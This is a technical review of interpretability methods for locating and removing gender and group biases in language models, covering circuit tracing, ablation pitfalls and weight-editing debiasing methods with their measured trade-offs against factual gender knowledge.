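Every experiment with latents depends on which directions a sparse autoencoder learned. Researchers can instead trace a bias through the model's own parts, such as neurons, attention blocks and the connections between them. They run the model on two texts that differ in one word, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes.

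### Replacing "nurse" with "man"

Vig and colleagues brought this approach to the study of bias in 2020 under the name causal mediation analysis. Let y be the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which in their example rises from about 0.14 to 13.1 when "man" replaces "nurse". The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in y:

total effect = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

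They then measured each neuron's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the text and giving only that neuron the value it had in the run with "man". The indirect effect here is the resulting proportional change in y. If y doubled to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1. They also measured the direct effect, which bypasses the neuron, by putting "man" in the text and holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

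The researchers tested several sizes of GPT-2 on 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. To study attention, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The small version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, each of which gathers information from other words in its own way. Copying the attention of ten heads changed the answer as much as copying all 144, partly because many of the other heads pushed the answer the opposite way.

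A large indirect effect shows that a neuron can change the pronoun, but not that it produces the stereotype. A neuron that is active only for words that are male by definition, such as "man" and "uncle", could have a large indirect effect even though it is inactive on the nurse prompt. Switching it off would damage the model's knowledge of what "man" means and leave the prediction for the nurse unchanged. GKnow helps to avoid mistaking such neurons for sources of the stereotype by testing stereotypical and factual gender separately.

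### Scoring every connection

Information passes along connections, or edges, from the output of one head or feed-forward block to the input of a later one. The small GPT-2 has 32,491 edges, so testing each with its own run is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all their indirect effects from two runs and one gradient calculation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the score of an edge from part u to part v as

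EAP = (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z is the output of u in the run with "nurse", z′ is its output in the run with "man", and ∇L is the gradient of a loss L with respect to the input of v. For this prompt, L is the model's score for "he" minus its score for "she", so an edge that supports "she" gets a positive value.

EAP overlooks an edge if the gradient happens to be zero in the ordinary run, a problem that integrated gradients also solve for latents. EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over m points between the two texts:

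EAP-IG = (z′ − z) · (1/m) · Σ ∇L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

The model runs on blends of e and e′, the word embeddings of the two texts. A blend of "nurse" and "man" corresponds to no actual word. Hanna and colleagues found that five points were enough.

They then build a circuit from edges with large scores, whether positive or negative. To test it, they run the model on "nurse" but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the run with "man". If the circuit carries the behaviour, the answer should hardly change. Its score is

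faithfulness = (c − b′)/(b − b′)

where b is the whole model's preference for "she" over "he" after "nurse", b′ is its preference after "man", and c is the preference when only the circuit keeps its "nurse" values. On 986 prompts about professions, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG reached a faithfulness of more than 0.8. Circuits chosen by actually testing each edge did better, but only up to about 500 edges. EAP-IG had a clearer advantage over EAP on other tasks. For making verbs agree with their subjects, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges.

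A circuit can have a faithfulness well above 0 without reproducing any of the stereotype. The preference is the logarithm of the odds, so the probabilities in Vig and colleagues' example give b = log(22.4/3.1) ≈ 1.98 and b′ = log(2.4/31.5) ≈ −2.57. With these values, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 would favour "she" by about 3 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 for the whole model. A circuit that made both pronouns equally likely would have c = 0 and would still score 0.57. If the researchers had replaced "nurse" with a word that leaves the pronouns equally likely, b′ would be 0 and the same circuit would score 0.

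The replacement word is one of several choices that affect the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including which parts of the model researchers replace, what values they insert, at which words they do so, and whether they ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the earlier studies it compares made all six choices the same way, so a faithfulness score means little without a description of the ablation.

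One variant of EAP-IG chooses edges by how much they change the model's whole output distribution, measured by KL divergence. Researchers usually judge the finished circuit by the same measure. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this match as an advantage, but it also makes a good score weaker evidence, because the edges were chosen using the measure that produces the score. Both EAP and EAP-IG need a second text that lines up with the original word for word. Such a text is easy to write for single words like "nurse" and "man", but would be hard to write for a bias that depends on a whole medical note.

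Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee completeness, as Hanna and colleagues stress. Suppose a model has two separate routes from "nurse" to "she", and either is enough to produce the usual preference. A circuit containing only one of them would get a perfect faithfulness score, but deleting it would leave the bias intact because the other route would remain. To support a claim that deleting a circuit removes a bias, researchers have to delete it and measure what the rest of the model does.

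### What researchers have found when tracing bias

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, used EAP to trace gender and nationality bias in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama-2. Their prompts covered 320 professions and 224 nationalities. They measured bias by adding up the probabilities of male words, or of words that made the sentence positive, among the ten most likely next words.

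They conclude that the bias is localized, but the evidence is weak. To reduce the measure by 90%, they had to ablate the top 40% of edges in the small GPT-2 and Llama-2, and 60% in the large GPT-2. Hanna and colleagues, by comparison, looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges. The measure would also fall if the model stopped producing sensible words, since nonsense contains few male or positive words.

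The important edges for gender and nationality hardly overlapped. The edges for gender overlapped substantially between two different sentences, but those for nationality had little in common even between "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so". The edges also changed when the researchers trained the models further on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test sentences.

To reduce bias, they replaced the values on the top 400 to 3,000 edges, depending on the model, with values from a text that had a neutral word in place of the profession or nationality. The table shows the change in bias and, in brackets, the change in score on a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical.

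| Prompt | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Afghan people are so" | −36% (−23%) | +9% (−3%) | −9% (−2%) |
| "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −30% (−18%) | −71% (−5%) | −35% (0%) |
| "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" | −22% (−1%) | −3% (−6%) | −29% (−6%) |
| "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised" | −20% (−3%) | −1% (−10%) | −25% (−7%) |

Bias fell in most cases, but in the large GPT-2 the effect changed from a small increase in bias to a 71% reduction when the prompt began with "As expected". A result on one wording is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the two mean almost the same thing.

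Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, applied EAP to a different bias, the tendency to write more positively about "us" than about "them". They tested the same two sizes of GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on 660 prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". They measured the probability of positive next words minus that of negative ones, using a list of words that people had rated for happiness. In longer continuations, all four models wrote more positively for "we" than for "they".

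The title's three adjectives have different amounts of support. For "localized", the paper cites circuits of 30 edges. But when only those edges kept their original values, the score for "we" prompts differed from the full model's by 61–86% of the full score, so the circuits missed most of the signal. The paper also reports that removing the top 5% of edges lowered the EAP score by 90% or more in several cases. That is a fall in the estimated importance of the edges, not in the bias. The direct test is to replace the values on those edges and measure the bias again:

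| Model | Change in bias, top 1% of edges | Change in bias, random edges | Increase in perplexity, top 1% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −3% | −2% | 440 |
| GPT-2 Large | −15% | −6% | 2,020 |
| Llama-2 7B | −26% | −6% | 6,256 |
| Llama-3 8B | −36% | −10% | 101,349 |

The top edges mattered more than random ones, but at least 64% of the bias remained. Replacing the top 10% instead of the top 1% made almost no difference in the two Llama models.

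The perplexity column is the evidence that bias and language ability are entangled. Perplexity here measures how poorly the model itself predicts ordinary text. The altered Llama-3 did only a little better than a model that gives every entry in Llama-3's vocabulary the same probability, which would have a perplexity of 128,256, the number of entries. Altering random edges usually did even more damage. Prama and colleagues therefore present the intervention as a diagnostic, not as a way to debias a model. The damage shows that this intervention is too crude to separate bias from language ability, though a gentler one might.

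The claim that the biased edges are unstable has the best support. After further training on Shakespeare, the small GPT-2 kept 92% of its top 300 edges for "we" prompts, but Llama-2 kept only 2%. Training designed to reduce the bias left 98% of these edges in place in the small GPT-2 and none in Llama-3. So a model can become less biased while keeping nearly all its top edges, and Chandna and colleagues' Shakespeare experiment suggests that the edges can also change without changing the bias. Anyone who certifies a model by listing its biased edges would have to trace them again after every round of training.

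It is also unclear how far these edges concern "us" and "them". In most of the experiments, the second text replaced the identity with a meaningless word, as in "Consider yourself abc. We are so". The pronoun stayed the same, so EAP favoured edges that respond to the word "liberals" over edges that distinguish "we" from "they". The researchers also tried swapping the pronouns, but the 30-edge circuits then usually matched the full model less well.

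### Does a circuit belong to one task?

If removing a bias circuit also damages all of the model's other abilities, the circuit may contain parts that the model needs for any task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for such parts in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, but none that concerned bias.

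EAP-IG identified the most important 10% of the model's parts for each of 1,000 examples per task. A task's circuit consisted of the parts identified in at least half of its examples. Consistency is the share of a typical example's important parts that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity compares the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is set to zero with the average loss from zeroing the other tasks' circuits.

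| Parts | Consistency | Extra accuracy lost on the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and blocks were therefore similar across examples, but deleting the circuit for addition hurt addition barely more than deleting the circuit for another task did. In one Llama model, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Neuron circuits were specific to a task, but few neurons were important in most of that task's examples. Circuits of SAE latents, which the researchers tested in one model, behaved much like neuron circuits.

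The broad pattern held with a second attribution method, although the gap for heads and blocks rose to 5.4 points. But the two methods picked out different parts. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The researchers also repeated the tests with average values instead of zeros, and the accuracy losses for heads and blocks correlated at 0.97 with those from the zero-value tests. So comparisons between circuits can hold when the ablation changes, even though Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are fragile.

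If bias circuits behave in the same way, removing heads or blocks would reduce a bias partly by damaging the model in general, as in the study of "us" and "them". Removing neurons would do less damage, but the neurons that matter for "The nurse said that" might not matter for another sentence about a nurse. To show that they had removed a bias, researchers would then need to test many new sentences and compare the circuit with circuits from unrelated tasks. Random edges alone are too weak a control, because a circuit of generally useful parts would also outperform them.

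### A change that works through an unused pathway

Researchers can also copy a single direction from one run to another instead of a whole neuron or block. If v has length 1, and x and x′ are the activations in the two runs, the patched activation is

x + (v·x′ − v·x)v

Even if this changes "she" to "he", v may not be where the model stores the stereotype. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows why.

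Suppose a feed-forward block has two neurons with values d and r, and later layers use only r. The value of d is 1 for nurses and −1 for engineers, but r is 0 for both. The stereotype reaches the output by another route, which contributes g = 1 for nurses and −1 for engineers. The preference for "she" is g + r, and because r is 0, the block does not affect it.

Now take v = (1, 1)/√2 and patch from the engineer's activation (−1, 0) into the nurse's (1, 0):

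(1, 0) − √2 · v = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The second neuron is now at −1, a value it never has on ordinary prompts, and the nurse's preference for "she" drops from 1 to 0. The difference between nurses and engineers came from d, which has no effect on the output, and v turned that difference into a change in r, which normally doesn't vary. The patch therefore only appears to have found the stereotype. Makelov and colleagues call d's direction disconnected and r's direction dormant.

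Removing v from every activation has a similar result. The nurse's activation becomes (0.5, −0.5) and the engineer's (−0.5, 0.5), so their preferences for "she" become 0.5 and −0.5. This halves the measured bias. The route that carries the bias is still intact, but the block now adds a signal that works against it. On a sentence where d was 0, that signal would be absent and the full bias would return.

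Makelov and colleagues found this effect in the small GPT-2, on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should continue with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction until patching it changes the answer as intended. Patching a direction in the neurons of layer 8's feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the component of that direction that has no effect on the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire block made the model slightly more confident in the right name, so it is very unlikely that the model stored the answer there.

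The same search worked well in the residual stream after layer 8. Patching a direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the ignored component was removed. The researchers therefore recommend searching in places like the residual stream, through which all information from earlier layers must pass, and checking a direction's role by more than its effect on the answer. They expect the illusion to be common within feed-forward blocks because these usually have about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for ignored directions.

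In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. Under that definition, they argue, even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions, so the test could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Atticus Geiger, who led the work on distributed alignment search, is an author of both papers.

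The objection has some force. A direction that a model uses can also have a component that later layers ignore, so finding such a component doesn't prove that the direction is unused. But the comparison with the whole block doesn't depend on the definition. If changing one direction in a block alters the pronoun and replacing the entire block doesn't, that change is poor evidence that the bias ran through the block. Someone who claims to have removed a bias by editing a direction should report both results.

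### When later layers compensate

Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a language model as it recalled facts, and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training and so might teach a model to cope without them. They also found that late feed-forward blocks tend to reduce the probability of the most likely word. If an ablation makes that word less likely, these blocks may reduce its probability by less, which would partly offset the ablation's effect.

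*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text in models of different sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete. It occurred even for some last-layer heads, which have no attention or feed-forward blocks after them, so in those cases it probably comes from the rescaling of activations just before the output.

Neither study was about bias, but their results also matter for tracing it. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the log odds of "she" after "The nurse said that", and later layers add 1.5 when the head is missing. Ablating the head would then lower the log odds by only 0.5. A researcher who ranks heads by ablation would underestimate this head's contribution by a factor of four, and a developer who deletes the head would keep most of the bias.

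Tracing the original model may not reveal the layers that compensate for a deleted head, because they may contribute nothing until the head is gone. Researchers therefore need to trace the model again after the deletion, and to ablate parts in combination as well as one at a time. Adversarial ablation is a stricter version of the same test that searches for the most damaging combination. Even if the pronouns become equally likely on the original prompts, a backup route may respond to other wordings, so researchers also need to test the altered model on sentences they didn't use to choose what to delete.

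## Can a stereotype be removed while knowledge of gender is kept?

Debiasing should remove a model's stereotype about nurses without removing its knowledge that a princess is female. Many debiasing tests check only for the stereotype. Veloso and Schütze built GKnow to test both, and found that switching off the neurons most responsible for stereotypes also damages a model's knowledge of factual gender. Shan and Mueller switched off SAE latents instead, and concluded that a model can lose bias and still recognise gender.

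### How GKnow works

Each GKnow prompt contains one kind of cue to gender and requires the model to produce a different kind. The five kinds are pronouns, explicit gender words such as "woman" and "female", first names, nouns with factual gender, and stereotyped terms. This gives 20 combinations, and the table shows the eight that require a pronoun or an explicit gender word.

| Cue | Expected answer: "she" | Expected answer: "female" |
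|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | | "She identifies as" |
| Gender word | "The woman is nice, isn't" | |
| Name | "Mary is nice, isn't" | "Mary identifies as" |
| Factual noun | "The sister is nice, isn't" | "The sister identifies as" |
| Stereotyped term | "The nurse is nice, isn't" | "The nurse identifies as" |

A prompt counts as stereotypical if the cue or the answer is a stereotyped term, and as factual otherwise. The experiments used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 prompts. The circuit analysis focuses on the prompt types in the table because the models gave the expected answer a probability below 0.3% in all the others. Veloso and Schütze follow earlier research in treating names as factual information about gender, though they acknowledge that guessing gender from a name can be wrong.

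### Circuits that work for both

Veloso and Schütze applied EAP-IG, the gradient-based method for scoring connections, to Llama-3.1-8B and to Olmo-7B, an open research model. For each type of prompt, they found the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour, then tested whether that circuit also worked on another type.

In Llama, a circuit found using only stereotyped prompts like "The nurse identifies as" fully recovered the model's performance on factual prompts like "She identifies as" (faithfulness of 1.0). Circuits for factual nouns such as "sister" transferred best to other tasks, and circuits for names transferred worst.

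Some of this overlap follows from the method. For a female-stereotyped subject like "nurse", the second text that EAP-IG needs contained "male" or another word that is male by definition, so the circuit can include parts that respond only to such words. In all these tasks, the model also ends by producing a gendered word, so every circuit needs the parts that produce it. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG circuits overlap a good deal even between tasks as different as addition and logic. The parts in the stereotype circuit are enough for a factual task, but the model could still use some parts only for the stereotype.

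### Switching off fifty neurons

Deleting parts of the model is a more direct test. Veloso and Schütze used integrated gradients to rank neurons by their contribution to answers on prompts like "The nurse identifies as". They set the top 50 to zero and tested the model on new prompts. The table shows the probability Llama gave to the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral answer ("they" or "person").

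| Prompts | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, before | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotypical, after | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual, before | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual, after | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The ablation would look like a success on a benchmark made up only of stereotypical prompts, because the stereotypical answer lost about 21 percentage points. Such a benchmark would not detect the damage on factual prompts, such as those about sisters or kings. Before the ablation, Llama preferred the expected answer on every factual prompt. Afterwards, it preferred the opposite gender on 5.5% of them and the neutral answer on another 4.9%.

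The fall from 67.7% to 47.0% also overstates the debiasing, because the lost probability went to the neutral answer. The odds of the expected gender over the opposite one fell only from 2.3 to 2.0 on stereotypical prompts, but from 12.8 to 6.5 on factual ones. The ablation therefore weakened knowledge of gender more than it weakened the stereotype in the choice between female and male. Still, "they" is a sensible pronoun for a nurse whose gender nobody has mentioned, so a developer might reasonably count the shift to neutral answers as progress.

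In Olmo, setting the 50 neurons to their average values instead of zero lowered the expected answer from 63.7% to 49.8% on stereotypical prompts and from 90.1% to 57.5% on factual ones. In Llama, the same treatment lowered these figures by only 6.1 and 3.3 points.

Veloso and Schütze also looked for neurons used only for the stereotype. They switched off 50 neurons in Llama that ranked highly for stereotypical prompts but not for the factual ones. The stereotypical answer barely changed, from 67.7% to 68.0%, and the model's preferred answers stayed the same. This is their best evidence of entanglement, because the neurons that matter for stereotypes also seem to be needed for factual gender.

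However, some of the shared neurons act very late. One neuron in Olmo's last layer ranks highly for pronouns whether they follow gender words, names, factual nouns or stereotyped terms, and its output makes "she", "her" and "woman" less likely. Across a set of stereotypical prompts, ablating five neurons in Olmo reduced the number of personal pronouns among its ten most likely next words from 308 to 130, while the number of verbs rose from 232 to 344. The model had lost some of its ability to produce pronouns at all. Any method that removes neurons like these will affect the pronouns after both "nurse" and "princess", because the same neurons help to produce "she" in both cases.

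### A gender direction derived from the weights

Earlier evidence of entanglement came from a method that starts at the output and works backwards. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) call it observable propagation. Let n be a list with 1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for every other word. If a model computed its scores in a single linear step Wx, its preference for "she" would be

n·(Wx) = (Wᵀn)·x

So Wᵀn is the direction in the activation x that determines the preference. In a real model, the researchers repeat this step for each layer along a chosen path, replacing nonlinear steps with their gradients and holding each head's attention weights fixed. The method needs almost no data, and they say that, unlike SAEs, it "privileges fidelity to computation over data".

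Dunefsky and Cohan tested GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on prompts like "My friend Jane is an excellent". They measured bias as the model's total score for "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" minus its total for "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". The direction behind this bias was almost the same as the direction behind the choice between "she" and "he", with a cosine similarity of 0.966 on one path and 0.977 on another. The bound from Samanta and colleagues' work on erasure implies that a linear map that removed the bias direction and left the pronoun direction intact would have to stretch some activations by a factor of at least 3.9.

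To test the bias direction, they paired 300 prompts containing male names with 300 containing female names. At each male name, they moved the activation along the direction by twice the difference between the paired prompts.

| Average score | Male names | Male names, edited | Female names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female-stereotyped over male-stereotyped jobs | −2.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| "She" over "he" | −5.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

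The average absolute gap in job scores between paired prompts fell from 8.0 to 1.3, but the model now preferred "she" after male names about as strongly as after female ones. Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that simple interventions of this kind will probably also harm desirable abilities, such as choosing the right pronoun.

The experiment shows that one direction affects both tasks, but it is a harsh test of debiasing. The edit made the model treat Mike as a woman and apply the stereotype about women to him. The score of 4.9 shows that the stereotype survived. Moving both groups to a midpoint might have confused pronouns less, but it would still have removed information the model needs to choose them.

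### Editing the weights

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm Through Model Adaptation*, measured the two kinds of gender separately. They used professions that people had rated from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for stereotypical gender, x_s, and once for factual gender, x_f. "Lifeguard", for example, has a stereotypical score of 0.6 and a factual score of 0. They then fitted a model's answers to the equation

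P(he) − P(she) = a_s·x_s + a_f·x_f + b

The coefficient a_s measures the influence of the stereotype, a_f measures the influence of factual gender, and b measures a general preference for "he". Ideal debiasing would bring a_s to zero and leave a_f unchanged.

To find where Meta's LLaMA 7B processes the stereotype, they added noise to the profession in the prompt and then restored the output of one feed-forward block at a time. The early layers at the profession and layers 18 to 25 at the last word of the prompt mattered most. They edited the later layers, partly because these seemed to carry less information about factual gender.

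Their method, DAMA, first computes which outputs of a feed-forward block would make the model say "he", "she" or "they" after a stereotyped profession. It then finds the directions in the block's actual output that are most closely linked with those differences, 256 of them in the 7B model, and projects them out of the block's last weight matrix:

W_new = (I − P_c)W

Here P_c is the projection onto the directions to be removed. The change is permanent, does not increase the model's size, and is made in about a third of the layers.

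| Model | Stereotype, a_s | Factual gender, a_f |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 |

In the 7B model, DAMA eliminated the stereotype by this measure, but it also removed 88% of the influence of factual gender. In the larger models, both coefficients fell by roughly similar proportions. The edit did little harm to general question answering, so tests of general ability would not have shown this loss.

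Even the success on stereotypes was specific to the task. WinoBias tests whether a model can work out which of two professionals a pronoun refers to. The 7B model was 40.3 points more accurate on sentences that fit the stereotype than on sentences that went against it, and DAMA only reduced this gap to 31.5 points.

### Protecting factual gender during erasure

The same researchers tried to fix this in *Dual Debiasing*. They replaced DAMA's way of finding directions with LEACE, and added a step to protect factual gender. The LEACE formula shows when protection is unnecessary. Let d be the covariance of the activation with stereotypical gender, and f its covariance with factual gender. Erasing the stereotype changes f to

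f − d · (dᵀΣ⁻¹f)/(dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

So factual gender stays intact if dᵀΣ⁻¹f is zero, meaning the two directions are at right angles once the activations are rescaled to vary equally in every direction. The paper's theorem guarantees protection under similar assumptions, including that the two signals are independent given the activation.

The researchers consider that independence unlikely in a real model, so in practice they give up the guarantee. Their method, 2DAMA, compares how strongly each direction is linked to stereotypical and factual gender, using 219 stereotyped professions and 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". It keeps directions that are strongly linked to factual gender and only weakly linked to the stereotype. A threshold sets how weak the link to the stereotype must be.

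| Model and method | Stereotype, a_s | Factual gender, a_f |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, original | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| With LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| With 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| With LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| With 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 |

On Llama 2 13B, the extra step preserved noticeably more factual gender but also kept a little more stereotype. On Llama 3 8B, the coefficients for factual gender and stereotype rose by almost the same amount, so 2DAMA mostly just erased less of both. In both models, about half of the stereotype's influence and slightly less than two thirds of factual gender's influence remained.

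In each of the 12 edited layers of Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA erased about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype and 54–69% of the covariance with factual gender. Yet the stereotype kept half its influence on the model's answers. The edit changes only feed-forward blocks in part of the model, so attention blocks and earlier layers can probably still carry the stereotype to the output. A certificate based on the 99% figure would have been misleading about the whole model, even though the figure is correct for the edited blocks.

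Losing factual gender is especially harmful in translation, because many languages mark gender where English doesn't. A model that translates "the doctor" into German has to choose between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin". The researchers edited a translation model and measured how much better it handled male than female professionals. Erasing the stereotype with LEACE raised this gap from 2.1 to 17.7 points in Czech. 2DAMA limited it to 14.6 points with a strict threshold and 7.2 with a looser one that kept more factual gender. In German, the strict threshold left the gap at 3.3 points, close to the original 3.7, but the looser one produced a 10.1-point advantage for women. Whether the threshold should be loosened or tightened therefore depends on the language.

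### Neurons for feminine, masculine and neutral language

All these measures except GKnow's treat the answer as a choice between female and male. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for a third group of neurons that responds to neutral language, such as "they" used for one person. The researchers ran thousands of feminine, masculine and neutral sentences through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared each neuron's average activation, and how often it was active, between one category and the other two. They assigned a neuron to a category if it responded clearly more to that category than to the others. Most of the assigned neurons were in the first few layers.

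The researchers then asked the models to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form, and switched off the neurons for the other two forms. When Llama had to write feminine sentences, the share of feminine words rose by 0.89 percentage points, while masculine words fell by 0.33 points and neutral words by 0.04. For sentences of about 20 words, that is about one more feminine word every five or six sentences. Most other changes were smaller, and some settings, such as neutral rewriting in Llama, didn't improve. Two older methods of choosing neurons often had the wrong effect, and one lowered the share of neutral words by 10.4 points when the target was neutral.

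Two people also rated 200 outputs. The share with the intended gender rose from 85.4% to 99.0% according to one rater and from 86.9% to 94.4% according to the other. The share that kept the original meaning rose from 98.0% to 100% according to one rater but fell from 93.4% to 85.9% according to the other.

You and colleagues therefore have some evidence that neurons can be sorted by the form of gendered language they support. But the instructions told the model which gender to use, and a model could follow them perfectly while keeping all its stereotypes. The experiment didn't test whether the model would assume that a nurse is a woman when no gender was given.

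### Neurons that respond to a change of group

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, chose neurons from pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic word, such as "A man approached the officer on the street" and the same sentence with "woman". A neuron's score is the average size of the difference in its activation:

score = average over pairs of |μ(a₁) − μ(a₂)|

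Here μ(a₁) and μ(a₂) are the neuron's average activations over the words of the two prompts. The researchers set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons, at most 40, to zero. They worked with two small Llama models and Salamandra-2B, a model with a strong emphasis on Spanish.

The bias test was BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. Some questions come with too little information to answer, and others include the answer. A positive bias score means the model leans towards the stereotype, and a negative score means it leans the other way.

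| Neurons for religion switched off | Too little information | Answer included |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, none | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 1B, 5 | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 1B, 40 | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3B, none | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3B, 5 | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3B, 20 | 1.5% | −1.7% |

Martra and colleagues attribute the erratic results to the absolute value in the score. A neuron that strengthens a stereotype and one that counteracts it can score equally high, so switching off a group of high-scoring neurons can increase or reduce the bias. In one experiment, removing five neurons made the model write that a police officer demanded to search a Black man instead of threatening to shoot him, but removing the same five also made a story about a Latino family more hostile. They propose using pairs in which one prompt is known to produce the biased answer, so that the score can be positive or negative.

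With at most 40 of its 131,072 neurons removed, the smaller Llama kept on average 99.49% of its scores on general benchmarks. Martra and colleagues take this as evidence that bias and general ability use separable circuits, but they also note that transformers tolerate small losses well. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model knows that a queen is female. Salamandra-2B was the only model in which they switched off neurons for gender, and they did not measure its knowledge of factual gender, so their results leave open whether a gender stereotype can be removed while that knowledge is kept.

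### Can both findings be right?

Shan and Mueller's results for gender conflict less with GKnow than their conclusion suggests. The model recognised names as well as before the intervention, but its bias fell by only 6.1%, and nearly all of that reduction was in three professions. This is weak evidence about how much removing the rest of the stereotype would reduce the model's knowledge of gender. Their case is stronger for race, where bias fell by about a third and recognition by two points, but GKnow doesn't cover race.

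The two studies also tested different knowledge. Shan and Mueller used names as their example of legitimate recognition, and the circuits for names transferred worst to GKnow's other tasks. Names may be easier to protect than "sister" or "king". Shan and Mueller also counted correct labels, which change only when the model's preferred answer changes. After ten neurons were ablated in Llama, the model still preferred the expected answer on 98.9% of GKnow's factual prompts, although the average probability had already started to fall.

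Then there is the place where they intervened. Shan and Mueller switched off latents at the last piece of the name or profession, before the dash that precedes the label. Veloso and Schütze describe no such restriction, and some of their shared neurons directly promote or suppress gendered words. A toy model shows why this could matter. Suppose a model computes s from stereotypical cues and f from factual ones, adds them up, and uses the sum to choose a pronoun:

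preference for "she" = g = s + f

For "nurse", s is 1 and f is 0, while for "princess", s is 0 and f is 3. Removing g makes the model assign equal probability to both pronouns after either word. Removing s changes only the prediction after "nurse". So stereotype and knowledge can be separable where the model processes the profession even if they are inseparable where it predicts the pronoun.

The order is reversed for the bias that Dunefsky and Cohan studied. The model infers gender from a name, then uses it to predict both the pronoun and an occupation. Removing gender at the name harms both predictions, so it would be better to intervene at the later step that turns gender into "nurse" or "programmer". This account of how real models work is still a guess, though it would explain most of the results.

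Latents might also separate a stereotype from knowledge of gender where neurons can't, if individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Two claims from late 2026 make this advantage less likely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

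If this holds for the neurons in GKnow, they may represent only gender, and stereotypes and facts would share them because both concern gender. Replacing neurons with latents would then not help much, since stereotypes and facts would also share a latent for gender. Cammarata's distinction between positive and negative activations also suggests a more selective intervention than setting a neuron to zero, which removes both of its functions. A researcher could remove only the positive or only the negative activations.

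Comparing neurons and SAE latents in the same model could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would take one model that already has SAEs, such as Gemma 2 9B, and use the same GKnow prompts to choose both neurons and latents. They would switch off each set only at the profession, then only at the last word, adding more neurons or latents until the stereotype had fallen by half. They would then compare the damage to factual nouns, pronouns and names on sentences that weren't used to choose the neurons or latents.

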